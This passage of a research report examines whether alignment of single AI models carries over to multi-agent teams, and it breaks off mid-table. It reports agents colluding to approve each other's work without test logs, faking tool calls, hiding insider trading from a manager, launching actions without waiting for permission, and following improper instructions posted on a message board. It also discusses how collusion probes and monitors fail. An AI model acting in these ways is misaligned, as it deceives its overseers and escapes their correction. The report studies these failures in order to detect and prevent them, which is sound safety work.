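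$$P(\tau) = E(\tau)\prod_t \pi_{\theta_{i(t)}}(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $i(t)$ is the agent that acts at step $t$, and $E(\tau)$ covers how tools, files and users respond. Training that changes any member's weights changes this product. Take the writer and reviewer that each cut corners on one ticket in ten, so that skipped work gets through on 1% of tickets. If a developer retrains only the reviewer, so that it approves one ticket in a hundred unread, the rate falls to 0.1%.

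The difficulty is $h_t$, what the agent has seen when it acts. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning AI Teams* that developers align a model as a single agent and test it with a single user. In a team, the same model sees part of a task and messages from other agents, and its training may not carry over to such input. The dispute is therefore mostly about how far alignment training generalises.

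### Harm that no member sees whole

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not stop the 2025 espionage campaign, because each subtask looked harmless. Shen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which splitting a harmful request into subtasks made attacks on models succeed more often.

Ordinary division of labour can have the same effect without an attacker. Shen and colleagues found in the transcripts of their consulting teams that agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that only had to search the web or project revenues did so without considering the ethics. Some agents emailed their concerns to colleagues, who ignored them and then left the senders off later emails. A refusal that would stop a job given to a single agent may therefore not stop a team, because the other agents can carry on without the one that refused.

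Human raters found the same gap as the AI grader. They scored 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams, and gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap also changed little across the 90 team designs the researchers tested.

But the same study contains some of the best evidence that training a model does reach the teams it joins. When Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4.1, the gap between single agents and teams shrank on some tasks, as mentioned earlier. The ethics scores behind those gaps, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed as follows:

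| Task | Gain for the single agent | Gain for the team | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| News recommender | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The teams improved on all three tasks when their members' weights changed. On the news recommender, the gap between the team and the single agent stayed because the single agent improved just as much. The table can't show which part of the training helped, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways and Anthropic may have trained it to work with other agents. Training individual models also seems to have affected groups in the cases described earlier, such as the Claude version that fixed prices less often after Anthropic dropped some business training.

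### Newer models and the same gap

It would be convenient if each new model narrowed the gap further. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on five Claude models, using a team of one manager and eight coders. In one task, the team built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, at an average cost of

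$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445$$

The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up. With the older Opus 4.1, the team caught about 5 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 59 points with the most capable model, Mythos Preview, or roughly 16 more missed patients out of 28. On the news recommender, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

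Testing Mythos Preview alone, or in a team on the news task, would have given a developer no warning of the sepsis result. Opus 4.5 had almost closed that gap in the earlier study, so it seems to have returned with later models, although the two studies organised their teams differently.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who are around. Coders in the teams kept to their own modules, ran the complete program on real data less often than a single agent did, and were less likely to fix it when they saw it failing patients. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is a correlation, and on the news recommender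 it was clear only for Opus 4.7.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. Group chats, code review and telling every coder to take responsibility for safety did not work reliably. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Teams then did about as well as single agents in every case except Opus 4.6 on the news task, where the gap only narrowed. The comparison included single agents whose prompts also stressed safety, so the teams probably didn't improve just because they were reminded about safety.

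This suggests that the members still had the values from their training, but the division of labour had kept them from acting on those values. Once the prompt made clear who was responsible, the model could apply the judgement it had learned in training. If so, step 4 is also misleading, because prompts can get a team to use a safeguard that is already in the model's weights.

A developer could instead train the model to fix every fault it notices, which would make it safer in the sepsis team. But every other customer uses the same weights, and Srinivasan and colleagues warn that agents can also cause harm by acting outside their assignments. Training individual models does affect how the team behaves, but developers can't easily tailor it to one team without side effects elsewhere.

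### Moral judgements in groups

*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) compared single models with groups on moral questions. Six fairly small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated their agreement with 90 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements were about whether it is acceptable to harm a few people for a greater good. Groups of six agents then discussed each statement for four rounds.

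For most models, a group's scores differed from the single model's even when all six agents were copies of that model. Agents often pushed each other toward the ends of the scale. When the researchers added a supervisor to bring the other agents to a consensus, they did not consistently move toward the kind of reasoning its model usually gave.

Erisken and colleagues conclude that tests of single models do not reliably predict what groups will decide. The data support a weaker conclusion, that single-model and group scores differ. Group scores might still be predictable from single-model scores. If groups regularly exaggerate their members' views, for example, a tester could allow for that. The single-model scores were also unstable. Reversing both a statement and its answer scale should have left the scores the same, but it often shifted them a lot, so the test is a poor guide even to the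 model being tested. The study also measured stated opinions, whereas the sepsis teams built something that worked badly.

### Agents that wait for permission only when alone

A mathematical model provides the clearest case of a group lacking a property that every member has. The property is corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) considers an agent that isn't sure whether its planned action would help or harm. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth 6 on average, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The agent's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to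 wait.

If the human sometimes decides wrongly, waiting has a cost. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out when an agent still waits. If its belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it waits when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how error-prone the human is. At $\beta = 1$, the human approves an action worth +1 about 73% of the time. With $\sigma = 1$ as well, the agent waits as long as $\mu$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range it is confident enough to act, or to switch itself off, without asking.

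They then add a second agent. Each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign unless its agent launches it without asking. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If the other agent were switched off, either agent would wait for the manager, because waiting is worth 0.49 and launching is worth 0.48.

If both campaigns run, however, they split one budget 40/60, so together they are worth $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Suppose agent 2 launches without asking. Agent 1's campaign then adds

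$$z = (0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2) - u_2 = 0.4(u_1 - u_2)$$

to the total. Agent 1 expects this to be $0.4 \times 0.96 = 0.384$. The variance of $z$ is 0.32, so the limit for waiting is now only 0.16, and agent 1 launches too. For agent 2, the corresponding numbers are 0.576 and a limit of 0.36. Both agents launching without permission is the only pair of fixed choices from which neither would depart. An agent that waits gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money.

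The example also works for agents that are more than barely willing to wait. If each agent expects $m$ from its own campaign and $-m$ from the other's, each agent alone would wait for any $m$ up to 0.5, but both launching is stable for any $m$ above 0.3.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigible agents always make a corrigible group when the values of the two actions are added together, since an agent's contribution is then the same whatever the other does. They found failures under many other rules for combining values. The earlier paper *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) derives conditions under which an agent stays corrigible even when it faces an adversary, so group settings don't always make agents lose this property.

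The agents in the model choose at the same moment and can't talk, so the result may not apply to every real team. An earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues used a different example, with two nations' cyber-defence systems. In that example, both waiting and both acting were stable, and everyone did better if both waited, so agents that could talk might have agreed to wait. In the advertising example, agent 1 would still gain by launching if agent 2 waited (0.41 against 0.39), so talking would help only if it changed what the agents believed or let them make binding promises. The failure also requires agents that doubt the manager's judgement and can launch without approval, so a harness that blocks unapproved launches would prevent it.

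The result strongly supports step 2, since a developer could test both agents alone and pass them both. It supports step 3 less strongly. These agents wait only because they calculate that they gain more by waiting, and a second agent changes that calculation. If training produced agents that wait for permission regardless of what they expect to gain, the group would wait too. Whether training can produce such a firm habit again depends on how well it generalises.

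### Reading several models at once

Step 1 is false for white-box inspection, because an inspector can read several models together. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, using committees of four agents running on copies of one open model. In some runs, two of the agents had a private channel and instructions to steer the vote. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to tell colluding agents from honest ones, then combined the readings from all four agents in five ways.

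They measured accuracy as the probability that a run with collusion scores higher than an honest run, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two of the five methods are especially informative. One simply takes the score of the most suspicious agent, and the other feeds all the agents' activations into one classifier. With the Qwen3 model, they did this well:

| Test | Most suspicious agent | All agents together |
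|---|---|---|
| Committees like those in training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hidden signals in a card game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New tasks, such as sabotaging code review | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| New tasks, with two colluders among eight agents | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Collusion that nobody had instructed | 0.49 | 0.73 |

In the card game, one agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner through innocent-looking table talk. Claude Sonnet read the transcripts and caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs, even when given examples from the probe's training data. Activations can therefore reveal collusion that a reader of the transcripts would miss.

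The scores for the most suspicious agent are also evidence against step 2. In groups of four with instructions to collude, inspecting one agent at a time worked about as well as inspecting all four together. That makes sense, because each colluder had been instructed to collude.

The results differ in the last row, where single-agent scores were no better than guessing and the joint classifier was only moderately accurate. That row comes from the game by Shi and colleagues described earlier, in which two agents learned to approve each other's work without seeing the complete log. This is what we would expect from step 2 for collusion that grows out of interaction, but it is only one game, and the probe had been trained on agents with explicit instructions. There may also have been no intent to collude for the probe to detect. An AI judge found openly collusive reasoning in only 2 of the 229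 collusive episodes, and Rose and colleagues say it is unclear whether the rest were deliberate or just poor judgement. A probe for deception would presumably also miss the sepsis coders, because they didn't deceive anyone.

A method with a respectable average score can still detect collusion poorly when false alarms must be rare. When Rose and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of honest runs, their best method caught 38% of the collusion on the new tasks. Suppose one run in a hundred involves collusion. In 10,000 runs, the method would catch 38 of the 100 collusive runs and also flag 99 honest ones, so nearly three in four alarms would be false. Rose and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over many interactions, but have not yet tested this at scale. In a follow-up study that they cite, the probes still ranked runs well when colluders knew about the monitoring, but an alarm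 with a fixed threshold could miss many more collusive runs.

### Who can use these safeguards

Reading a team this way requires the activations of every member while the team is running. Retraining is less demanding in one respect, because changing one member is enough to change the team.

| The team's members | Who can retrain them | Who can read them all together |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of an open model | Whoever runs the team | Whoever runs the team |
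| Copies of one company's closed model | That company | That company |
| Closed models from three companies | Each company, for its own model | Nobody, unless the companies cooperate |

The claim that a composed team "escapes every safeguard" is therefore wrong. Better-trained members made better teams on all three of Shen and colleagues' tasks, and probes detected collusion among agents that had been told to collude. A more defensible claim is that these safeguards reach a composed team unevenly, and that testing its members alone doesn't show how far they reach. The sepsis results are good evidence for this, at least for Claude models.

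The full claim is closest to true for teams that mix closed models from several companies. Each company can still train its own model, but none can inspect the team as a whole. Drexler recommended this kind of diversity because it makes collusion harder. A developer who follows that advice may lose one of the few ways to look for collusion inside the models.

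## Training the whole team as a way to make it safer

A developer who controls the weights can run the whole team, score what it does, and update the weights on that score, rather than retrain one member at a time and hope that the effect carries over. This is called multi-agent reinforcement fine-tuning, and according to premise 2 of the safety argument, it is also what leads to collusion. The worked example of the writer and the reviewer suggested that it could make a team safer or less safe, depending on the grader. In a few experiments since 2025, researchers have tried to use it to make real models behave more safely.

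### How the training works

Most methods for training the coding team's writer and reviewer together use the same kind of reinforcement learning as for a single model, except that each attempt is a complete run by the pair. The pair attempts one ticket several times, and the steps in each attempt get an advantage equal to that attempt's score minus the average across all the attempts. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more probable and steps with a negative advantage less probable.

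Many methods also divide by the spread of the scores, which keeps tickets with widely spread scores from dominating:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

Here $R_k$ is the score of attempt $k$ out of $K$.

The developer must also choose between shared and separate weights. Shared weights are updated using data from both roles, while separate weights let the writer learn only from writing and the reviewer only from reviewing. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, tried both on small Qwen3 models. With the smaller model, separate weights scored about 3 points higher on coding, where one agent wrote programs and the other wrote tests. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, shared weights did better (39.6% against 35.2%), perhaps because the two mathematics roles overlap and each can learn from the other's data.

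Comparing scores within a group of attempts is fair for a single model, because every attempt answers the same prompt. In a team, it stops being fair after the first turn, because the reviewer may see good code in one attempt and bad code in another. The scores are then weak evidence of which review was better. Zhao and colleagues therefore branch at every turn. Each agent produces four candidate replies to the same situation, the software compares them, and the run continues from the best one. Training with whole-run comparisons lowered an 8-billion-parameter team's success on one set of programming contests from 17.6% to 10.3%. Training with branching raised it slightly, from 17.6% to 18.1%.

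They also tested how much training together matters. In one task, two agents plan a path across a grid. A single untrained agent solved 5% of the puzzles, and two agents trained separately and then combined solved 16%. Two agents trained together solved 96%, but only 6% after the researchers swapped their roles. If a safety habit depended this heavily on the team it was learned in, it might disappear when someone replaced a member.

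### Why one score per run is not enough

Suppose the reviewer handles three tickets in a row, and the writer's test log never reaches it. The rule is to reject work that comes without a log, so the developer scores each rejection 0 and each approval −1. Four runs might go like this:

| Run | Verdicts on the three tickets | Score of the run | Advantages with one score per run | Advantages with one score per verdict |
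|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject, reject, approve | −1 | +1, +1, +1 | +0.5, +0.75, −0.25 |
| 2 | Reject, approve, approve | −2 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.5, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 3 | Approve, approve, approve | −3 | −1, −1, −1 | −0.5, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 4 | Approve, approve, reject | −2 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.25, +0.75 |

(The table leaves out the division by the spread.) With one score per run, run 1 scores 1 above the average, so training strengthens everything in it, including the approval that broke the rule on the third ticket. Run 4 has the only correct verdict on that ticket but gets no training signal. If the software compares each verdict with the verdicts on the same ticket in the other runs, it weakens the bad approval in run 1 and strengthens the correct rejection in run 4.

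Over thousands of runs, the undeserved credit in run 1 would cancel out, like the credit for pointless detours. But long runs with several agents are expensive, and a developer who can afford only a few hundred may never do enough for the errors to cancel.

### Rewarding the evidence

In November 2026, *PROVE* applied credit of this kind to the game in which two agents learn to approve each other's work without the required log. The game itself awards points for verdicts that match the truth, but the reward used for training depends on the evidence behind the verdict:

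| Did the complete log arrive? | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | +1 |
| Yes | Wrong | −1 |
| No | Reject | 0 |
| No | Accept | −1 |

A lucky guess earns nothing under this scheme, and an agent earns more by obtaining the log and judging it correctly than by rejecting everything. A simple program decides whether the log arrived, rather than a language model, which the agents might persuade. The program cuts the log into pieces of 50 characters and checks that at least 99% of them appear word for word in the messages.

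Each call to the model earns credit for what it affects. A verdict gets the reward in the table. A message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts, because it influences what each can check. A private reflection gets the reward of the same agent's next verdict. A step in an agent's own task gets +1 if the agent's final answer is right and −1 if it's wrong. The software then compares each call with the corresponding call in the other three runs of its group. By the later episodes, those runs have different histories, so the comparison is less clean than the one Zhao and colleagues insist on. That may matter less here because the reward for a verdict doesn't depend on how the earlier episodes went.

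The training used Qwen3.6-27B and took 192 interactions, in 12 updates of 16 each. It changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Each interaction lasted six episodes, long enough for collusion to form, and the agents kept their memories and the game's misleading feedback throughout.

After training, both agents accepted without the log in 1.0% of episodes, down from 65.0%, when tested on ten task sequences of ten episodes each that were not used in training. They solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before, a difference well within chance. They also almost never colluded in the last four episodes of each sequence, which went beyond what they had trained on.

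Because the trained agents rejected more, they were told more than three times as often as the untrained agents that a rejection had been wrong, so their game was no easier. After such feedback, untrained agents wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule in 78% of cases, and trained agents did so in 32%. After writing such a reflection, untrained agents accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for trained agents.

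Giving the agents credit for their own tasks mattered. They use the same weights to do the work and to review it, so training them to review can make them worse at the work. After four updates, a version without this credit solved 80.8% of its tasks and colluded in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 86.7% and 8.3% for the full method.

The trained model also colluded less in changed versions of the game. Training reduced collusion from 51.7% to zero with a reworded rule, from 40.0% to zero with half the message limit, and from 51.7% to 1.7% with double the limit.

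The researchers also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both agents were untrained. The untrained partner hardly changed, at 69.0%. The path-planning team, by contrast, collapsed when its agents swapped roles. In *PROVE*, the reward for a verdict does not depend on what the partner decides, so a reviewer has little reason to adapt to one partner's habits.

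That also makes it an unusual kind of joint training. The two agents play together and share credit for messages, but they get no reward for a joint result. It is closer to the process-based supervision Ought recommended than to the end-to-end training Ought feared.

### What PROVE leaves open

The 1.0% figure comes from the version of the game in which the log can never arrive, so rejecting is always right. In the version that allows longer messages, agents are supposed to accept good work after checking it. Once a complete log had arrived, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time, about as often as before training. But 33.0% of their verdicts were still acceptances without a complete log, down from 47.5%. Over a third of those acceptances followed a log that was complete but in a format the program didn't recognise. With a more lenient check, 21% of verdicts still counted as careless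 approvals. Training therefore reduced careless approval much less in this version, which is more like ordinary work.

These results all come from one game and one model, with only two agents at a time. Several closed models from larger companies colluded more in the same game, but none had been trained on it.

The rule also has to be one that a program can check. A harness can confirm that a test log arrived, but deciding whether the tests covered the cases that matter to the shop's customers takes judgement. The agents must also be unable to tamper with that program. *PROVE* points out that agents in the July incident faked tool calls in their own transcripts, and suggests signed tool outputs or logs that nobody can rewrite.

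We can work out from the reward table how well such a check would have to resist forgery. Suppose a writer sends a forged log, the check mistakes it for a real one with probability $f$, and the writer's work is correct with probability $p$. The reviewer's expected rewards are

$$\text{accept: } f(2p-1) - (1-f) \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } f(1-2p)$$

Accepting yields more reward when $f > 1/(4p-1)$. This threshold is about 40% if the work is correct 87% of the time and 33% if it is always correct. So the reward can still work with a check that is far from perfect, and the threshold falls only a little as the agents improve. But training also reinforces any forgeries that succeed, so $f$ may not stay low.

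### Other teams trained for safety

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to answer users' requests together. One agent answers. The other judges whether the answer is unsafe or a needless refusal, and if so suggests changes. Its main reward is the improvement it causes, meaning the score of the revised answer minus the score of the original. The researchers measured how often attackers got an unsafe answer and how often the system refused a harmless request:

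| System | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Single untrained model | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| Single model trained on the same goal | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| Untrained pair | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| Pair in which only the adviser trained | 8.1% | 22.4% |
| Pair trained together | 4.6% | 9.9% |

This comes close to the four-way comparison needed to test the safety claim, and the jointly trained pair did best. But the experiment measured harmful answers, which are a different problem from collusion. Training one model alone also achieved most of the pair's improvement over the single untrained model, reducing unsafe answers to 13.2%.

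The experiment also produced a small example of what Ought predicted for end-to-end training. When the adviser's reward depended only on whether its advice improved the next answer, the advice stayed useful, but the adviser became less accurate at judging whether an answer was unsafe. Anyone relying on those judgements to monitor the pair would have been misled, even though the pair's answers were improving. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by rewarding an improvement only if the adviser had also judged the original answer correctly.

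In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained teams against attackers that were learning at the same time. The attackers rewrote harmful requests to get past the defenders, which earned reward for staying safe and for doing their jobs. The tests used teams of three small Qwen2.5 models. In one test, an attacker tampered with the user's instructions on coding tasks, and every agent could message every other. With the 7-billion-parameter models, joint training cut successful attacks from 34.9% to 14.9%, only slightly better than the 17.9% for an untrained team with one guard agent. The advantage over the guard was larger when two agents reported to a third, where 5.1% of attacks succeeded with joint training and 10.3% with the guard.

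Even after training, 40.5% of the agents in the fully connected team behaved unsafely at some point in the coding test. The final output was usually safe, but harmful content still spread inside the team, which would matter if agents could act before anyone saw the output. *Evo-MARL* (2025), an earlier method of this type, lists adaptive attackers, larger teams and agents with memory as open problems.

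*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how much of this a developer could get by training single models. The researchers placed seven open models in a simulated investment firm that receives an insider tip about a merger. They measured how often the agents traded on the tip, hid this in their report, and kept lying when their manager asked directly. They then trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading or teams. In a further stage, a small honest model corrected the larger models' word choices as they wrote.

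| Share of all runs with lasting deception | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 62% |
| After training on honest examples | 16% | 30% |
| After the further stage | 6% | 15% |

The team improved a great deal without being trained as a team, but at every stage it was still at least about twice as deceptive as the single agent. Joint training for honesty should have to beat this baseline, and Onyame and colleagues did not test whether it would.

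### Training for performance

Much other work on training teams measures only how well they do their tasks. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains one 4-billion-parameter model by having it play both sides of simple games, including tic-tac-toe, a small version of poker and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each move gets credit for the rewards that come after it, and the software compares a player only with others in the same role, because the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage. When used in two existing team designs without further training, the model raised their average scores by 3.5 and 3.0 points. In this report's terms, this is teamwork training, since the skill carried over to teams the model had never trained in.

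When a partner gave it a hint in Hanabi, the model reasoned, "Maybe they want me to play this card to the stack?" Inferring a partner's unstated intentions makes an agent a better teammate, but two sellers would need the same skill to keep prices high without exchanging a message. Yuan and colleagues report a drop in "inter-agent misalignment", but they use the term for agents that ignored each other or strayed from the task, so the drop is not a safety result.

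In *LangMARL*, Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) assign credit in words and leave the weights unchanged. A language model reads the record of a complete run and describes how each agent helped or hurt the result. Other model calls turn these comments into changes to each agent's prompt. The method is meant to prevent what they call credit drift, in which an agent that did well gets a new prompt because of a teammate's mistake. By this report's definitions, the result is still a composed team, but one under strong selection pressure. People can at least read both the comments and the new prompts.

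| Method | What earns reward | What changes | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Success of the team and of each role | Weights, shared or separate | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | Results in games | One model's weights | None |
| Yao and colleagues | Success of the team | Prompts | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Safe answers without needless refusals | Two agents' weights | Fewer unsafe answers |
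| Pan and colleagues | Resisting attacks and doing the task | Each agent's weights | Fewer successful attacks |
| *PROVE* | Verdicts with evidence, and correct work | One shared adapter | Far less collusion in one game |

Better performance can hide a change that matters for safety. In the coding team that Zhao and colleagues trained, the tester earns its own reward when a program known to be correct passes its tests. Tests so easy that almost any program passes them would earn this reward in full. A second reward, based on how the team's program does on hidden tests, discourages such lax testing. During training, the two agents needed fewer and fewer turns to agree, which the researchers take as a sign of closer collaboration. Easier tests would also reduce the number of turns. The team's programs did get better, so lax testing can't be the whole explanation, but the number of turns alone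 doesn't show whether it was part of it.

### What each kind of training may teach

Anderson expects every way of training agents together to have its own hazard, and warns against treating collusion as the only one.

Cooperative training may make agents defer to other agents, and OpenAI blames its own teamwork training for part of what happened in July. Anderson would find that explanation fairly reassuring. It would be worse if agents had learned to coordinate as a general way to score well, because developers could not then remove the habit by changing one kind of training.

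Training that rewards each agent for its own contribution may lead agents to claim credit falsely and hide their work. Anderson gives the example of agents that do research together and can see each other's changes to the code. The group might still perform better than before, so a developer who watched only the results could miss the problem. This is a prediction, and no known incident supports it yet. The risk should be greatest where a judge has to work out who did what from the agents' own messages, as the critic in *LangMARL* partly does, and smallest where credit depends on a fact about the run, such as whether a log arrived.

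Competitive training may encourage exploitation, and Claude's behaviour in Vending-Bench Arena after such training is the best evidence for any of these hazards. Anderson adds a less obvious risk. An agent that learns to resist manipulation by its rivals may also hold on to its current goal more tightly, making it harder for people to correct. Some of that resistance would have been useful in July, when agents dropped their own tasks because strangers on a message board asked them to. Developers want agents to resist other agents but still defer to the people in charge, and it is unclear whether training can teach one without weakening the other.

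The last hazard comes from trying to fix the others, because punishing agents for behavior a grader detects can teach them to hide it. Anderson thinks agents might learn to evade monitors even if nobody trains against the monitors directly.

*PROVE* largely avoids this problem because agents that secretly agreed to approve each other's work would not get more reward unless they could also forge the logs.

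### When joint training is the safeguard

Joint training is a safeguard when it rewards something the agents can do honestly and can't easily fake, and when it lasts long enough for bad behavior to appear. A team that trained only on the first episode of the verification game would have learned nothing about collusion, because no pair colluded that early. Joint training is a hazard when the agents earn a reward for a joint result that one produces and another certifies. The coding team's closed ticket is such a reward, and an obvious one for a company to choose.

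The evidence for the second half of this is weaker. *PROVE* calculates that training on the game's own points would favour accepting without the log, but its experiments did not train such a team. Training one would be an easy and direct test of premise 2, with the same model, game and 192 interactions, and only the reward changed.

The results also suggest the option of training only some of a team's agents. When only one of the two agents in the verification game had the trained adapter, both accepted without the log in 8.5% of episodes, compared with 65.0% for two untrained agents. A developer could train an open model as the reviewer and combine it with other companies' closed models, whose weights the developer can't change. Nobody would have rewarded that team for a joint result, so most of the reason to think composed teams are safer would still apply. However, the reviewer would insist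 only on the kind of rule it was trained on, and the developer would still have to find out how the rest of the team behaves.

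## How untrained teams are tested before and during use

The argument that composed teams are harder to align ends by claiming that a developer who can't retrain a team's members has only prompts and tests, and that these are inadequate. Surveys provide fairly good evidence of how accurate these claims are, though they cover AI agents in general and not only teams.

### What developers do in practice

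Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the builders of 20 agent systems and surveyed people who worked on 86 systems in use or on trial. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers varies:

| What developers reported | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Used existing models without further training | 70% | 20 |
| Wrote prompts by hand, sometimes with a language model's help | 79% | 53 |
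| Used an automatic prompt optimiser | 9% | 53 |
| Had people check the results | 74% | 31 |
| Had a language model judge the results | 52% | 31 |
| Checked the results against fixed rules | 42% | 31 |
| Had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers) | 75% | 20 |

So most developers use off-the-shelf models and write prompts by hand. Those without a benchmark relied on user feedback, watching the system in use, and A/B tests, which compare results from two versions given to different users. One developer used no automatic tests and adjusted the agents by hand for each client. A/B tests can also add to the selection pressure described earlier.

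People also oversee these systems during use, which the phrase "ad hoc tests" leaves out. In 68% of the systems, an agent took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and in some of them experts approved each action before it happened. This can protect users better than a test before release, provided the person sees the steps where agents make mistakes. Someone who approves the coding team's finished change doesn't see the reviewer agent accept a test report that it had reason to doubt.

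Developers also have trouble telling whether a change has helped. Some of the developers Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because new ones broke their systems. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products. Of these, 17 had little confidence that model updates improved their products, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and 7 had no explicit criteria for a good result.

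Companies publish little about how they test agents for safety. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had published safety tests of the agent itself. Companies may run tests that they don't publish, so these figures don't show how much testing happens. Responsibility is also unclear, because one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third puts it to use.

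### What the companies that train models test

The companies that train models publish more about testing, mostly in system cards. Anderson found in August 2026 that these cards contained only two kinds of multi-agent test, Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of ability for Claude Opus 5. Anderson missed at least one, because Natural20's *mythos 5 just got released* reports that the card for Claude Mythos 5 lists a 93.3% score for a group of subagents on BrowseComp, a web-browsing test. This test also measures ability, so Anderson was right that the cards contained very little about how groups misbehave.

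A week after Anderson's essay, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added tests of whether agents communicate without being asked. One is the message-board test mentioned earlier, where some posts contain improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. On difficult hacking tasks like those behind the July incident, 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% of Astra's.

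These tests are useful, but they give one agent messages that people wrote in advance. Anderson points out that tests of a single agent can't show how a whole group would develop. OpenAI also acknowledges that none of these measurements cover an agent's tendency to contact other agents working for the same user in the same Codex harness, which is the setup an ordinary coding team runs in. Staff had noticed this tendency in internal testing.

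Anthropic has studied groups of agents outside its system cards, in the experiments with sellers, swarms and rival programmers described earlier. But it says that "we know very little" about how agents behave in complex, real-world settings with many agents.

### Counting the possible teams

Suppose a developer can choose from $m$ models and has $k$ versions of the prompt for each of $r$ roles. There are $mk$ ways to fill each role, so the number of different teams is

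$$(mk)^r$$

The coding team has three roles, each filled by one of four candidate models with one of five prompts, so there are $20^3 = 8{,}000$ possible teams. Adding a fifth model would nearly double this to $25^3 = 15{,}625$. If a team's memory can hold any subset of ten given notes, each team also has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible memories, which multiplies the number of configurations by 1,024.

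A developer who has settled on one team can test that team and ignore the other 7,999, so the number of possible teams overstates the developer's problem. The number matters more to a company that sells a model, because it can't test the model in every team its customers might build. It also matters to a developer who changes the team often, since results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

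A tester who does want to compare all these options can do so without running every possible team. Trying each combination of model and prompt on its own in every role takes only 60 tests, which can find any fault that lies in a single member. But a fault may need two members, such as a writer that fakes reports and a reviewer that accepts them. To find it, the tester needs every possible pair of members to appear together in some team, and 400 teams are enough. The tester can choose them by numbering the 20 options for each role from 0 to 19. For each of the 400 combinations of planner and writer, the tester adds their numbers, divides by 20 and uses the remainder as the reviewer's number. Every reviewer then works with every planner exactly once and with every writer exactly once.

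Tests could still miss a fault that appears only with one particular combination of planner, writer and reviewer. This matters more if a team's behaviour often depends on the exact combination of members, prompts and tools.

### Four settings and four different repairs

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, give some reason to think it often does. They tested composed teams in which each agent worked for a different person and the people's requests competed for something scarce. In 77 scenarios across four settings, they compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

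| What the agents shared | Team | Coordinator | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
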